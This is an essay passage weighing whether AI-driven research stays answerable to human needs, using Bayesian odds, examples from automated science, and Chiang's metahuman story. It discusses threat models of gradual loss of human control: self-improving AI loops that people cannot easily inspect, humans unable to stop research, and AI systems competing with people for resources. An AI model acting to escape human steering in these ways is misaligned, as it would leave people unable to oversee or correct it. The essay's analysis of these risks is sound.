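Research has needed people all along, so both hypotheses predict exactly what happened with telescopes, simulations and screening robots. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each. Here that ratio is 1, so neither the existing history nor another century of the same kind should change a reader's odds, whether the reader began by thinking the firm link four times as likely as the conditional link or the reverse.

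The history does count against a different claim, that every step people hand over to a machine weakens the link. If that were true, and each handover had a one in five chance of visibly breaking the link, the probability of seeing no break in ten handovers would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The starting probabilities in the table are only illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of the actual history | Probability after |
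|---|---|---|---|
| Firm link | 40% | 100% | 48.7% |
| Conditional link | 40% | 100% | 48.7% |
| Eroding link | 20% | 10.7% | 2.6% |

So the history should reassure people a little. Under both the conditional and the eroding link, we would expect a break if research stopped needing people. The history lowers their combined probability from 60% to about 51%, and the whole reduction comes from the eroding link. The probability of a milder version of erosion, with a one in fifty chance of a break at each handover, would fall only from 20% to 17%.

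Sceptics have a good answer to the odds argument. Anyone can invent a hypothesis that fits the past and predicts a disaster next. For example, the hypothesis that science serves people until somebody builds a telescope mirror wider than 50 metres fits the record, but it is no cause for worry because nobody can say why the size of a mirror would matter. The conditional link deserves a serious starting probability only if there is a reason to think that science stays useful to people because it needs them.

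Kulveit and colleagues support their claim by citing the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states developed more responsive institutions largely because they relied on their citizens for taxes and soldiers. This is evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from outside science. Within science, development of the antibiotic zoliflodacin stalled when its owner lost interest and resumed when others cared about it, so people's willingness to do the work clearly affects the direction of research. This doesn't show that deliberate choice and judgment would fail without that willingness. The evidence makes the conditional link plausible, and the firm link remains plausible too.

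Good results under partial automation would not settle the dispute either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified economic model in which wages rise for years as machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over all of them. It is unknown whether science would follow the same pattern, but the model shows that benefits can last for years and then reverse without any warning in the trend.

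### Several steps at once

Much of the dispute is about particular differences between AI and earlier machines, since the odds depend on whether those differences matter. Jimenez and colleagues stress that AI agents compress several stages of research into one process. Georgescu imagines a tool that reads the spectrum of a newly found planet, works out what its atmosphere contains, compares it with known planets, runs simulations and adds it to the catalogue. Astronomers already automate each of these tasks, so only the combination would be new.

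The yeast robot Adam also ran from hypothesis to interpretation without stopping, so combining steps has a precedent. More fields can now do this, which gives people fewer chances to notice a mistake. If a project passes through five people between its steps, and each has an independent 10% chance of spotting a certain flaw, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If one person checks only the finished product, the chance is 10%, unless that person looks much harder.

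Thomas DeWitt, a climate scientist, replies that he thinks the break with the past may help people. In *The new AI for science is different*, he compares older neural networks to a forecaster who looks at many pairs of weather maps and then draws tomorrow's map by intuition. A language model can instead write an equation or an algorithm that produces the forecast, and a person can inspect it. He cites researchers who used OpenAI's o3-mini to find an exact solution to a simplified model of a magnet, where an older network would have given approximate answers that nobody could verify. This is an advantage when the output is short, but mathematicians found the Riemann proof unreadable even though its seventeen million lines are in Lean, a language that people designed.

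### Trained dispositions

A trained model, unlike a telescope, tends to favour some ideas over others. Krenn and Champion want developers to build in such tendencies on purpose, by turning curiosity, surprise and interest into quantities that a machine can maximise. In one well-known method, programmers reward a game-playing agent for actions whose results it can't yet predict, and agents trained this way learn to play many games without using the score.

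One common measure of surprise is how far an observation changes the probabilities of the hypotheses under test:

S = Σ p_after × log₂(p_after / p_before)

If two hypotheses start at 50% each and an experiment moves them to 90% and 10%, the surprise is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. An experiment that leaves them at 50% has a surprise of zero. A machine that maximised this number would learn efficiently, but the formula doesn't measure whether anybody wants to know which hypothesis is true.

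It is harder to specify what makes an idea interesting. Krenn and Champion report that they still can't explain it, even after more than 100 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society helped to rate over 4,000 AI-generated ideas.

Sceptics can fairly say that instruments have always favoured some results, as when a screening assay flags compounds simply because they glow. People also have preferences that don't match what the public needs. Biologists, for example, crowd around familiar genes. Developers can also retrain a model. The remaining difference is that a model's learned preferences, like those of the anomaly trigger at CMS, are harder to question than a person's. A colleague can ask a biologist why she favours a familiar gene and argue with her. A language model also applies its preferences in every field.

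### A few makers

Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, observes that most frontier AI research and AI-enabled science now take place in the private sector, often with academic partners, and that universities struggle to supply the data and computing power they require. Manyika is a senior executive at Google and acknowledges being closely involved.

Scientists had limited access to important instruments before AI. Galileo decided who received a good telescope, and physicists have only one Large Hadron Collider. AI is more open in some ways. Manyika reports that more than 3.3 million scientists in over 190 countries have used AlphaFold's predictions, far more than will ever book time on a large telescope. But Galileo lost his advantage within months because others could grind lenses, whereas few laboratories can train their own frontier model. CERN also answers to the governments that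 fund it.

The most specific danger is that methods will grow more alike. Jimenez and colleagues expect this to happen when many groups consult the same models, and more so if funders use similar models to judge proposals, because these may favor proposals that resemble past work. They want funding agencies to support unfashionable methods and track how varied their projects are. Science would still depend on people, but a small number of them would have much more of the power to steer it, and their refusal could still stop the work.

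### Systems that improve themselves

No telescope ever designed a better telescope, but Jimenez and colleagues worry that AI-generated knowledge will become training data for later AI systems, which will then produce more of it, in a loop that people can't easily inspect. They quote Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

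Tools have long helped to make better tools, and engineers could not design a modern chip without computers. Narayanan and Kapoor add that self-improvement would not remove the limits that lie outside AI. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, which looks too confident now that AI systems do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. They also concede, in a footnote to the guide, that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI does begin to improve itself. Their argument about outside limits remains strong for drugs, where trials take years whatever the AI can do, but it is much weaker for mathematics, where a system can propose and check a proof on the same computer.

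### Machines as the audience

Unlike AI, past instruments could not read the results they helped to produce. Qi proposes that scientists publish an AI agent with a paper, so that readers can ask it about the methods and the approaches the researchers decided against. The agents for two papers could then compare assumptions with each other and suggest new work. People would evaluate the suggestions and develop the best ones, so the agents would act more like research assistants than like an audience for the papers.

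Kulveit and colleagues expect AI's role in culture to grow. If AI systems become a large share of culture's consumers, people may start to write mainly for them, as video makers already cater to recommendation algorithms. In science, a dull or useless line of work usually dies out because nobody reads it. AI systems that read, cite and extend such work could keep it going after people had lost interest.

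Of all the proposed differences between AI and earlier instruments, a non-human audience for research has the least precedent and the least evidence that it matters yet. The sceptic's best reply is that people still pay for the computing and can stop. That is true today, and machines read research mostly for the convenience of people who ask for summaries. The reply would fail only if the machines' work earned enough to cover its computing costs.

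### "Catching Crumbs from the Table"

In a one-page story for *Nature*, Chiang (2000) imagined what science might look like at the far end of this process. Ted Chiang later renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science", according to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*. The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal, 25 years after anyone last submitted original research to the journal. Metahumans, whose parents chose a gene therapy for them as embryos, now do all the new science. They share it from brain to brain, and the journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant humans.

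In the story, human scientists have turned to interpretation. Some decipher metahuman texts, and others reverse-engineer metahuman devices. A few study metahuman laboratories from a distance, including a giant collider under the Gobi Desert, using a portable detector that metahumans made and no human understands. Critics compare this work to Native Americans researching bronze when European steel was already available. The editor answers that people live in abundance and don't compete with the metahumans, so they can study for its own sake.

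The story is close to the automated scenario that Humphreys set aside in 2009, though its researchers are altered humans, not machines. People benefit from the results but no longer choose the questions or judge the findings, and they have no way to stop the work. Human parents have almost entirely stopped choosing the therapy, because a child who joins metahuman culture becomes incomprehensible to them. The research continues anyway, with a new collider.

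In Chiang's story, questions that matter to humans may go unasked. A therapy that let adults upgrade their minds gradually would close the gap between humans and metahumans, but the editor suspects that it "might not even occur to metahumans to explore it". The metahumans aren't hostile, but they have lost touch with what humans want to know. Kulveit and colleagues fear a worse outcome, in which AI systems compete with people for land and energy. Chiang's story assumes abundance and leaves that possibility out.

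The editor closes by reminding readers that the people who invented the metahumans' technology were no smarter than they are. This is true, but it gives readers no say in what the metahumans study next. Mathematicians who began reading the Riemann proof in November 2026 were doing something like the editor's first kind of interpretation, with the advantage that they had set the problem themselves and could question both Alpöge and Claude.
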